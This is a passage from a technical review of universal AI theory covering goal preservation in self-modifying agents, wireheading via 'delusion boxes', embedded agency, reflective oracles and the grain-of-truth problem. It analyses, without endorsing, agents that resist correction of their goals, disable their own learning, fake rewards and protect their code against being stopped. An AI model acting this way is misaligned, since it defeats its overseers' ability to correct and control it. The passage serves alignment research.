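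The hyperagents' transfer to mathematics grading comes closest to such a comparison, but the language model and the tests did not change. Duan and colleagues (2026), whom Lu cites, distinguish systems that only change their own method of improvement from systems whose changed method has been shown to produce better successors. They consider it an open question whether such gains accumulate reliably over generations.

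Ren and colleagues recall an early case in which self-changes did not accumulate without human help. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, but its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed the unproductive rules by hand.

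## Will an agent that can change its goals keep them?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite their own code, but they can't change the tests that define success. An agent that could rewrite its whole program could also change its goal, and some goals are very easy to achieve. For example, a chess program could give itself full marks for every game, whether or not it won.

### Why a rational agent would refuse

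In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable agent would protect its goals. Such an agent decides whether to change itself the way it decides anything else, by predicting the consequences and evaluating them by its current goal. If an arsonist suggests that a book-loving agent adopt the goal of burning books, the agent can foresee that its future self would burn them. Its future self would be satisfied, but that satisfaction doesn't count toward its current goal, so the agent refuses.

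By the same reasoning, the agent should welcome changes that make it faster or better at learning, because these have lasting benefits for almost any goal. Omohundro expected it to check each change for side effects on its goals, because one small error could spoil its whole future. He also doubted that designers could avoid the problem by forbidding self-modification, since a system that can't alter its own code might build another system to do the forbidden computation.

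The argument assumes that the agent has a utility function to judge the change by. Omohundro thought self-improving agents would acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles. This part of the argument is weaker, because the agent's present goals may not determine which utility function it should adopt. If a program has to play both chess and checkers, and nobody has settled how much a win at each is worth, many different utility functions would make its preferences consistent.

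Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent may change a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the time during which the utility function stored in the agent's memory is zero. If memory is scarce, the agent may delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. It may also adopt a new goal as a commitment to influence other agents. Omohundro considered commitment the most interesting exception and the other two unlikely in practice.

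### Three ways to value an easier goal

Whether an agent refuses an easier goal depends on how it calculates value. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of doing so. In its model, every action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any change at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do.

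Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent plays one quick game per step and wins 60% of them, each win is worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A constant utility of 1 per step is worth 10 in total, so playing on as before is worth 6. If the agent replaces its utility function with the constant one, all moves will be equally good under the new function from the next game on, so suppose it types nonsense and loses every time. It can still win the present game, because the change takes effect afterwards.

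| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy assumed to choose later actions | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the easier goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

The *hedonistic* agent accepts the easier goal because it judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy that always chooses the utility function that returns 1 is optimal for this agent, whatever other actions it takes. At worst, the agent may then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop.

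The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, so it values a harmless change to itself and a disastrous one equally. The player in the coin game made this mistake by valuing the three-dollar offer at thirteen dollars. Agents are typically ignorant in this sense when their designers treat them as entirely outside their environment.

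The *realistic* agent refuses. Its value function is

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h,a)=\mathbf{E}\left[u_t(h,a,e)+\gamma\,V_t^{\text{re},\,\pi_{t+1}}(h,a,e)\right]$$

Here h is the history, a the action, e the next percept, u_t the present utility function and π_{t+1} the policy that the action installs. V is the value of everything that follows under the new policy, still measured by u_t. In the example, the agent expects 0.6 from the present game and nothing from later ones. Replacing π_{t+1} with π_t in the formula would make the agent ignorant.

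### The theorem and what it assumes

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent never changes itself for the worse. If its initial policy π₁ is optimal according to the realistic value function, then for every history h that the agent's own actions can lead to,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\bigl(h,\pi_t(h)\bigr)=Q_1^{\text{re}}\bigl(h,\pi_1(h)\bigr)$$

Judged by the original goal, the agent's next action is therefore as good as the one its original policy would have chosen, whatever policy it has adopted by time t. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute the same actions faster, but only in ways that don't make its actions worse by that goal.

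The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent considers a successor policy that would lose 5 units of value after a percept that has a probability of 0.001. Switching would lower the expected value by 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045 compared with keeping the current policy. An agent following an optimal policy wouldn't accept even so small a loss, so its next policy must be optimal too, and the same argument applies to the policy after that.

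Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, had published a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases its value, and he proved that this never happens. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers all the best policies, however they break ties.

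The theorem needs three important assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly. It must know which actions would change it and what the changes would do, so the problem of trusting a successor's reasoning does not arise. Its utility and percepts may depend on the actions that result from a change but not on the change itself, a condition Everitt and colleagues call *modification independence*.

They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is a correct prediction of how well the present goal will be met. The result is still useful to designers because it shows that a utility function need not penalize self-modification, and it would be hard to penalize self-modification without also penalizing useful improvements.

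An agent that preserves its goals will also preserve mistaken ones. Suppose the designer of the chess agent forgot to reward draws and wants to correct this. The corrected agent would play more safely and win only 50% of its games. Under the agent's present utility function, the correction is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, compared with 6 for staying as it is, so the agent has a reason to resist. It may also remove exploration that its designer added, such as Thompson sampling, if exploring lowers its expected reward according to its own prior.

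### Agents that make small mistakes

Since no real agent chooses perfectly, one might hope that a nearly perfect agent would do only slightly worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this need not be true. They studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. After t − 1 steps in which such an agent could modify itself, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

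$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent can lose. The first term grows exponentially with t, because a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. A loss in the distant future can therefore be very large when it arrives and still count for less than ε when the agent decides.

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can adopt a series of programs that work perfectly for 44 steps and then never do anything useful again. The loss at that point is the full 10 units, but discounted to the first step it is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. With γ = 0.99, the same error permits such a failure only after nearly 700 steps, so a more patient agent is safer for longer.

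An agent with a fixed program could also follow a plan that stops working after 44 steps. The contrast Tětek and colleagues draw depends on assuming that a fixed agent's error stays below ε in every new situation, while a successor's may not. This assumption is reasonable if the error comes from a search procedure that is slightly inaccurate each time it runs. The fixed agent will keep running the same procedure, but a self-modifying agent may have replaced it with a much worse one.

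Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 of the 10 available units. If its predictions of the next percept are off by at most 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. These limits stay the same over time, with or without self-modification, because the agent rejects any successor it judges to be worse using its nearly correct knowledge. An error in the discount factor also doesn't make the loss grow over time.

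The result about slightly wrong goals offers limited reassurance because it requires the utility function to be nearly right for every possible history, whereas a designer's mistake is more likely to be serious in a few unusual situations. The result about imperfect choices is pessimistic because it describes the worst case and assumes that no human corrects the agent. Tětek and colleagues show that a small limit on today's error gives no guarantee about the distant future, but they do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate.

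They also remark that the theorem of Everitt and colleagues holds only with probability 1, and that an exception to the stronger version is easy to find. The exception would presumably involve percepts to which the agent gives zero probability, since a successor could behave badly after them without lowering the agent's expected utility. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every percept a positive probability, which seems to exclude this case.

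### Changing the inputs instead of the goal

An agent that chooses perfectly and keeps its utility function may still get a high score by changing the function's inputs. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, so it could alter the program that reports the results. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. All the agent's observations of the outside world pass through the box, which the agent can program to change them in any way. At first, the box leaves them unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents modelled on AIXI, mostly by informal arguments.

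The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box, it will do so by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. Its goal has always been the reward it receives, so it has not mistaken its goal. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent this.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the real task takes ten steps, but the box could produce convincing observations in two. The box is the better choice if its chance of working is above 1 in 256.

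The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next observation, so it makes the box produce a monotonous sequence. It only has to learn that a box exists, which takes far fewer wrong predictions than learning how the whole world works. If all the environments with a box have a combined prior probability of 2^−20, while the true environment has 2^−1000, the agent makes roughly 20 errors before it can start using the box, compared with roughly 1,000 to learn the true environment.

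The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It can't learn anything new about the world beyond the box from a program it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau argued this for an agent that already knows its environment and expected the learning version to behave similarly.

They then make the agent mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite its code. Suppose the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The reward-seeking agent then gets the maximum reward exactly as long as its own code survives. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. It can fake its reward and still watch the world for threats, because the box can leave the rest of each observation unchanged.

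The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice because it needs information about threats to stay alive, but real observations are hard to predict and lower its utility. The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before using the box, or pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, which makes it more cautious, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

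Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent behaves as designed, but only because its goal is information. A designer who wants an agent to win chess games or keep a water tank from overflowing needs another solution.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

A chess robot whose goal is to make a register of its wins as large as possible can increase the number in the register without winning any games. Omohundro suggested in his talk that the utility function should refer instead to what happens in the world. The register would then be only a record, and changing it would not increase the robot's utility.

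Hibbard developed this idea into the *model-based utility function*. The agent learns a model of its environment from its history and applies its utility function to the state of the model instead of to its observations. Suppose the chess agent could make a delusion box display a win after every game, but would then lose every game because it could no longer see the board. An observation-based utility function values this at 1 per game, while a model-based one values it at 0 because the model includes the box, so the display is no longer evidence of a win. Playing honestly is worth 0.6, so an agent with the model-based function leaves the box alone. Hibbard's theorem implies that it also won't change its utility function in order to use the box.

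This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but an accurate model is not quite enough. A model could predict every observation correctly without containing anything that clearly corresponds to a game of chess, which would leave the designer with nothing for the utility function to refer to. In a later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposed agents that also model their own calculations of future value, to stop them from corrupting the source of their rewards.

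Designers may not be able to write down the right utility function. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn it while interacting with the world, but Everitt and colleagues warn that this can conflict with goal preservation. Suppose an agent serves one drink per step, and its present utility function gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. At the next step it will learn what its user prefers, and there is a 30% chance that it will then replace "tea" with "coffee" in its utility function. With γ = 0.9, refusing to learn and serving tea forever is worth 10 under its present function. Learning is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, so a realistic agent would disable its own learning.

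The conflict disappears if the goal stays the same and only the agent's beliefs change. If the agent's goal is to serve whichever drink the user prefers, and it starts out 70% sure that the user prefers tea, then serving tea forever is worth 7. Learning the preference raises this to 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7, so the agent has a reason to protect its ability to learn. What the user says must count as evidence about the goal, not define it. Otherwise, the agent could do just as well by influencing what the user says.

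### Changing oneself as a commitment

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by adopting a different one, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival can take 3 units from an agent, and the agent could punish the rival only by giving up 1 more unit. The rival knows that the agent would not punish it after the theft, because that would only add to the loss. If the agent first adopts a utility function that values revenge and shows the rival its new code, the rival leaves it alone. Measured by the original utility function, the change saves 3 units.

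This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes modification independence and so excludes rivals that respond to the change itself. A realistic agent with a correct model of the rival would make the change. The prediction that agents keep their goals is therefore weakest where others can inspect an agent's code, and programs are likely to be easier to inspect than people.

AIXI can't make such a commitment, because it has no way to represent a change to its own program. Soares's *Failures of an embodied AIXI* shows this with a small game. Two robots stand in neighbouring squares of a simulated world. The first carries cargo worth $1 and runs a program that the player supplies. The second carries cargo worth $100 and will trade if it can verify that the first will drop its own cargo. The second robot can't simulate a huge program, so it looks only at the first eight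 memory registers of the first robot's computer. It trades only if these contain a short, simple routine that will drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

A small program written for this game rearranges its registers, makes the trade and returns with the $100. AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, never does this, however large it is and however often it plays. It controls only its output register, and the trade depends on registers that hold its program. Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl doesn't apply here, because it assumes the agent's program is not part of the world.

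A commenter objected that the small program wins only because its author knew the rules, whereas a version of AIXItl that could edit its own code would start without knowing what its edits do and would probably replace itself with something useless. This explains why a learner might fail at first, but not why AIXItl still fails after unlimited practice. Letting AIXItl edit its code does raise a real difficulty, though. An agent can learn about most things by trial and error, but a bad experiment on its own program may leave it unable to try again. Soares agrees that connecting AIXItl's output to its code would produce a different agent, about which nobody can prove much.

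In his second game, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate, and neither needs to read the other's code. One of them can exploit the other for 3 points, but only after a long calculation that heats up its computer. The other can measure the computer's temperature and refuses to cooperate if it rises, which leaves both with 1 point. An agent that could stop calculating for a while would get 2 points. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, so it always gives off heat and gets 1 point.

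Soares acknowledges that these games are artificial, and his argument about them is informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since tried to state such failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

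## Can a universal agent be part of the world it predicts?

AIXI loses Soares's games because nothing in its environment can affect how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him. A real AI runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes agents that have to model themselves as part of their environment, and later work has mostly adopted their term.

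Orseau and Ring had already proposed several degrees of embedding in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. A more cautious approach keeps AIXI's exchange of actions and percepts and changes what the agent can believe about where its actions come from.

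### A world with two AIXIs

AIXI's mixture contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own choices in this way, so the mixture does not include any environment that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

Adding environments that are harder to compute doesn't solve the problem. If the hypotheses may use a halting oracle, the agent that plans best with all of them needs a stronger oracle than they have, so it is still not among its own hypotheses. The usual guarantees of good prediction require the true environment to have positive weight in the mixture, so they don't cover two AIXIs that meet. The two might still predict each other well, but no theorem ensures it.

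### One predictor for actions and percepts

The most direct way to put the agent into its world is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, so that the same hypothesis must explain both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with this predictor *joint AIXI*. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter studied it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Joint AIXI's actions come from a process that is not among its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They used a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that some sequence of actions prevents the predictor from ever fully learning the rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward repeatedly falls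 short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, however long the history gets.

AIXI's ordinary mixture cannot fail like this, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture gives the correct rewards a total probability of at least 1/1,024, whatever the actions are. Under the joint predictor, the total probability of the correct rewards falls to zero.

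The repair is to divide the predictor's probabilities by their sum, a step known as Solomonoff normalisation. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the corrected predictor eventually learns any computable environment that does not involve chance, even if an adversary picks the actions. Suppose that after action 1 the original predictor gives the correct reward of 1 a probability of 0.6 and the wrong reward of 0 a probability of 0.001, with the rest missing. The correction turns 0.6 into 0.998. The original predictor's error therefore comes almost entirely from the probability it leaves for the sequence ending. An agent that interpreted this missing probability as death would calculate a 40% risk of dying in a harmless world.

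Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the harmful sequences when choosing its own actions. Their result therefore rules out a general guarantee for the uncorrected predictor, but it does not show that the agent behaves badly in ordinary environments.

### The grain-of-truth problem

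A more thorough solution would be a set of hypotheses that includes the agents who reason with it. Game theorists had looked for one since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game. They proved that the players learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth*. When this condition holds, the players also come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

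The condition is hard to meet. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player assigns probability 0.6 to the other always playing heads and 0.4 to the other always playing tails. Player 1 starts with heads and player 2 with tails. Player 1 concludes that player 2 always plays tails and switches to tails. Player 2 concludes that player 1 always plays heads and stays with tails. Player 2 has now seen player 1 play heads and then tails, a sequence to which it had assigned zero probability, so it can no longer use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

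Adding player 1's real strategy to player 2's list of hypotheses can change player 2's best strategy. That new strategy then has to go on player 1's list, which can change player 1's best strategy and start the cycle again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop as the core of the problem. A solution needs a set of strategies that already includes the best responses to beliefs about that set.

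Some small sets of strategies qualify. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a given round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the set. But the set covers only one known game and leaves out nearly everything a real opponent might do. For larger sets, game theorists mostly proved impossibility results.

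### The program that contradicts its predictor

Players who predict each other by simulation face an infinite regress, because player 1 has to simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle* to avoid this. It answers whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, prints a certain symbol with a probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

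The difficult case is a program written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle on whether it will print "heads" with probability above 1/2, then prints "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. The oracle can't always answer yes, because the program would then never print "heads", and it can't always answer no, because the program would then always print "heads". If it answered yes 30% of the time, the program would print "heads" with probability 0.7, which is above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. The only consistent behaviour is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then prints "heads" with probability exactly 1/2, the value at which the oracle is allowed to randomise.

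The probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues assigns probability 1/2 to a similar self-referential sentence. In both cases, a small uncertainty at one exact value prevents the contradiction.

An agent can find out the probability that another program gives a particular output without running that program. It first asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. The agent can do this even if the other program is asking similar questions about the agent, so there is no infinite regress.

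The oracle must also handle programs that may run forever without printing anything. Suppose a program prints "heads" with probability 1/2, prints "tails" with probability 1/4, and otherwise never prints anything. The oracle must answer as if the probability of "heads" were some number between 1/2 and 3/4, with "tails" getting the rest. These probabilities sum to 1, so an agent that uses the oracle doesn't have to interpret missing probability as death or ignorance. However, the way the oracle divides the missing 1/4 between the two outcomes is arbitrary.

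To choose between two actions, the agent can write a program that compares them. If their values are V₁ and V₂, both between 0 and 1, the program prints "first" with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V_1-V_2+1)$$

and the agent asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may pick either action at random. Ties are what makes the exact best action hard to compute for an ordinary program, and here they cause no trouble.

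### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device in 2015 to build *reflective AIXI*. Its hypotheses are environments that programs with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. Such a program can also carry out the best policy for a mixture of these environments. The agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended this in 2016 to a solution of the grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) report in a longer version of that work, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, and they supply one. Their set contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out, including all computable ones. It also contains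 a strategy that works like a Bayesian mixture of the entire set, so a player can use it to represent complete ignorance of what the others will do.

The proof covers two situations. If the players know the rules of a repeated game and see each other's moves, ordinary Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a set tolerance by changing strategy. If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, Bayesian players may stop exploring too early, as AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues therefore let them use Thompson sampling. For any tolerance above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is within that tolerance of the best response then approaches 1.

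Matching pennies shows how players with no reason to randomise can still reach an equilibrium. A Bayesian player never gains by tossing a coin, because some definite action is always at least as good. But if player 1 expects heads and tails with equal probability, both of its actions have the same value, and the oracle picks one at random. If each player cares almost entirely about the present round, both end up choosing heads about half the time.

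Wyeth and colleagues also explain why earlier impossibility proofs don't apply. John Nachbar's theorem assumes, roughly, that for every random strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that always picks actions the random strategy is reasonably likely to pick. With the oracle, the set can violate this assumption. One strategy in the set uses the oracle to find what program number t would do in round t, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is one of the numbered programs, so this strategy disagrees with each of them in at least one round.

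Dean Foster and Peyton Young instead argued that if the payoffs in matching pennies were changed by tiny random amounts, the two actions would almost never have exactly equal value. The players would stop randomising, and each would either fail to predict the other player or miss a chance to exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only countably many strategies and games, so the payoffs can't be changed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's treatment of silent programs can also be set to make the values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but an equilibrium that depends on such exact adjustments is not a very realistic model of two people playing a game.

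The assumption that all players use the same oracle is a larger problem. There are many reflective oracles, and they fill in missing probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for human players, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is much easier to accept when an agent uses the oracle only to predict itself.

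Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers. The Thompson-sampling strategies can then be limit computable too. By this measure, reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI's exact policy, which may be one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, even though reflective AIXI can reason about agents as powerful as itself.

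### What Self-AIXI's proof left out

An agent that predicts its own actions faces the grain-of-truth problem even when there are no other agents. Self-AIXI's mixture over policies can learn the agent's real policy only if that policy is among the mixture's hypotheses. But the policy depends on the mixture, so changing the hypotheses may change the policy they must include.

In 2023, Catt and colleagues assumed that suitable hypotheses exist without constructing any. Wyeth and colleagues supplied them by letting both mixtures range over programs with a reflective oracle, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently did something similar. The 2023 proof also assumed that the agent behaves sensibly after actions it would not normally take. Wyeth and colleagues called this assumption "technical and slightly unnatural" but kept it.

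A small example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose an agent plays the same short game repeatedly. Going left ends the game with a reward of 0.3. Going right leads to a button, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses it and 0 otherwise. The agent knows these rules, but its model of itself gives only a 20% chance that it would press the button. Going right therefore seems worth only 0.2, so the agent always goes left and never learns that it would press the button.

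In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee removed the assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. In the example, the agent eventually goes right by accident. Pressing the button is obviously the better action there, so the agent presses it, and its model of itself improves. Once it assigns a probability above 0.3 to pressing the button, it goes right on purpose.

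Their proof generalises this. Suppose the agent has two actions and acts at random with probability 0.001, so it takes each action with probability at least 0.0005. Any sequence of three actions then has a probability of at least one in eight billion. Because this tiny probability never shrinks, the agent cannot remain badly wrong about what it would do along that path. If it chooses well at every step and predicts its later choices accurately, its whole policy is nearly optimal.

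The agent never stops taking random actions, so it can only come within some chosen distance of the best value. These random actions also make it unsafe in a world with traps. If one of the two actions is always fatal and the agent takes it only when acting at random, it survives for about 2,000 steps on average.

### An agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee also introduced *AIQI* (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that predicts how much reward will follow each possible action, given the history and its own later behaviour. It takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random ones. AIQI has no model of its environment. Practical learning programs often work like this, but every earlier universal agent with a proof of optimality used such a model.

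The main difficulty is that the agent sees a percept immediately after acting but has to wait to find out how much reward followed. Kim and Lee solve this by giving the agent several predictors that take turns. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent should eventually come within 0.1 of the best value, then by their theorem it can count rewards over 66 steps, round the totals down to the nearest thousandth, and use 104 predictors. Each predictor works at every 104th step, and by then the total that followed its previous prediction has long been known. The extra 38 steps are needed for the proof, which also has to consider short paths that the agent might have taken.

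Kim and Lee proved that AIQI stays within any chosen distance of the best value in the long run if its hypotheses contain the true relation between its actions and later rewards. That relation depends on AIQI's own policy, so this is another grain-of-truth condition, and a reflective oracle can satisfy it. If several AIQI agents play a game, each eventually plays close to a best response to the others.

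Doing without a model has a drawback. Suppose someone else controls the agent at first and never presses the button after going right. AIQI predicts what follows an action under the behaviour it has observed, so it may learn that going right leads to nothing. AIXI could learn from the same history how the environment works and plan something better. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail to learn from another policy's actions in cases where AIXI succeeds.

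### Actions as causes and as evidence

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues combine self-prediction with the idea behind joint AIXI. Each of their hypotheses is a whole *universe*, which describes the behavior of both the agent and everything else. The agent's own actions can therefore change its beliefs about the rest of the world, which isn't possible with Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures.

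The difference matters when an agent meets another that resembles it. Suppose the two play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The first agent considers two universes equally likely. In the friendly universe, both agents run a program that cooperates with probability 0.9. In the hostile universe, both run one that cooperates with probability 0.1. Within each universe, the two agents choose independently.

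An agent that treats its action purely as a cause keeps its beliefs about the universes fixed while it considers what to do. It therefore expects the other system to cooperate with probability 1/2 whether it cooperates or defects itself. Cooperating is worth 1 point on average and defecting 2, so the agent defects.

An agent that treats its action as evidence updates its beliefs on it. If it cooperates, it is probably running the cooperative program, so the probability of the friendly universe rises to 0.9. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.1. The two policies therefore compare as follows:

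| | Chance that the other cooperates | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, action as cause | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Defect, action as cause | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Cooperate, action as evidence | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Defect, action as evidence | 0.18 | 1.36 |

The second agent cooperates, and two agents of this kind get 2 points each, while two of the first kind get 1.

AIXI belongs with the first agent. Its hypotheses take the actions as inputs and don't have to predict them, so an action alone can never confirm or refute any of them. When Self-AIXI considers an action, it updates its model of itself but not its model of the environment, which here includes the other player, so it would defect as well. Kim and Lee analyse AIQI in environments that react to each action with fixed probabilities, so their theorem gives it no special reason to cooperate with a copy. Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans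 and colleagues treat their actions as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture between the two kinds, in which universes don't gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, but each universe may still use the actions as evidence for its own predictions.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for treating actions as evidence. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits today's language models, which estimate what usually follows a piece of text and can't easily separate an action's effects from what it indicates. Neither reason shows that the predictions are right. The model that types a random door code and expects the door to open also treats its own action as evidence, but its prediction is wrong because the people in its records knew the code and it doesn't. Treating an action as evidence is sound only if the connection between the agent's choice and the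 rest of the world still holds when the agent itself is choosing.

The advantage can also disappear as the agent learns. Suppose several rounds of cooperation have made it 99.9% sure that it is in the friendly universe. Defecting would now lower this only to about 99.1%. The agent would still expect the other to cooperate about 89% of the time, so defecting would be worth about 2.8 points in this round and cooperating only 1.8. Cooperating would remain better if the agent expected its choice and the other's to match even when it knew which universe it was in, as it should if the two are exact copies in identical situations.

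Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior supports belief in such similarities. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two different agents takes about 2,000 bits, while one with two copies of the same agent might take only 1,020. The prior then gives the universe with copies 2^980 times the weight of any particular universe with an unrelated second agent. But there could be around 2^1000 unrelated agents of that size, so all of their universes together would outweigh the one with copies by about a million to one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior connects the agent's policy with its environment, but the connection may be very weak until the agent has seen evidence of similarity.

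Their main convergence theorem requires the grain of truth condition to hold for whole universes. Agents that satisfy it come to play an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices are related to other agents' choices. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agents never take. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are. When exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma, such an equilibrium allows both to cooperate, whereas a Nash equilibrium of a single round requires both to defect.

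To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor for their own predictions.

### Why self-improvement is still missing

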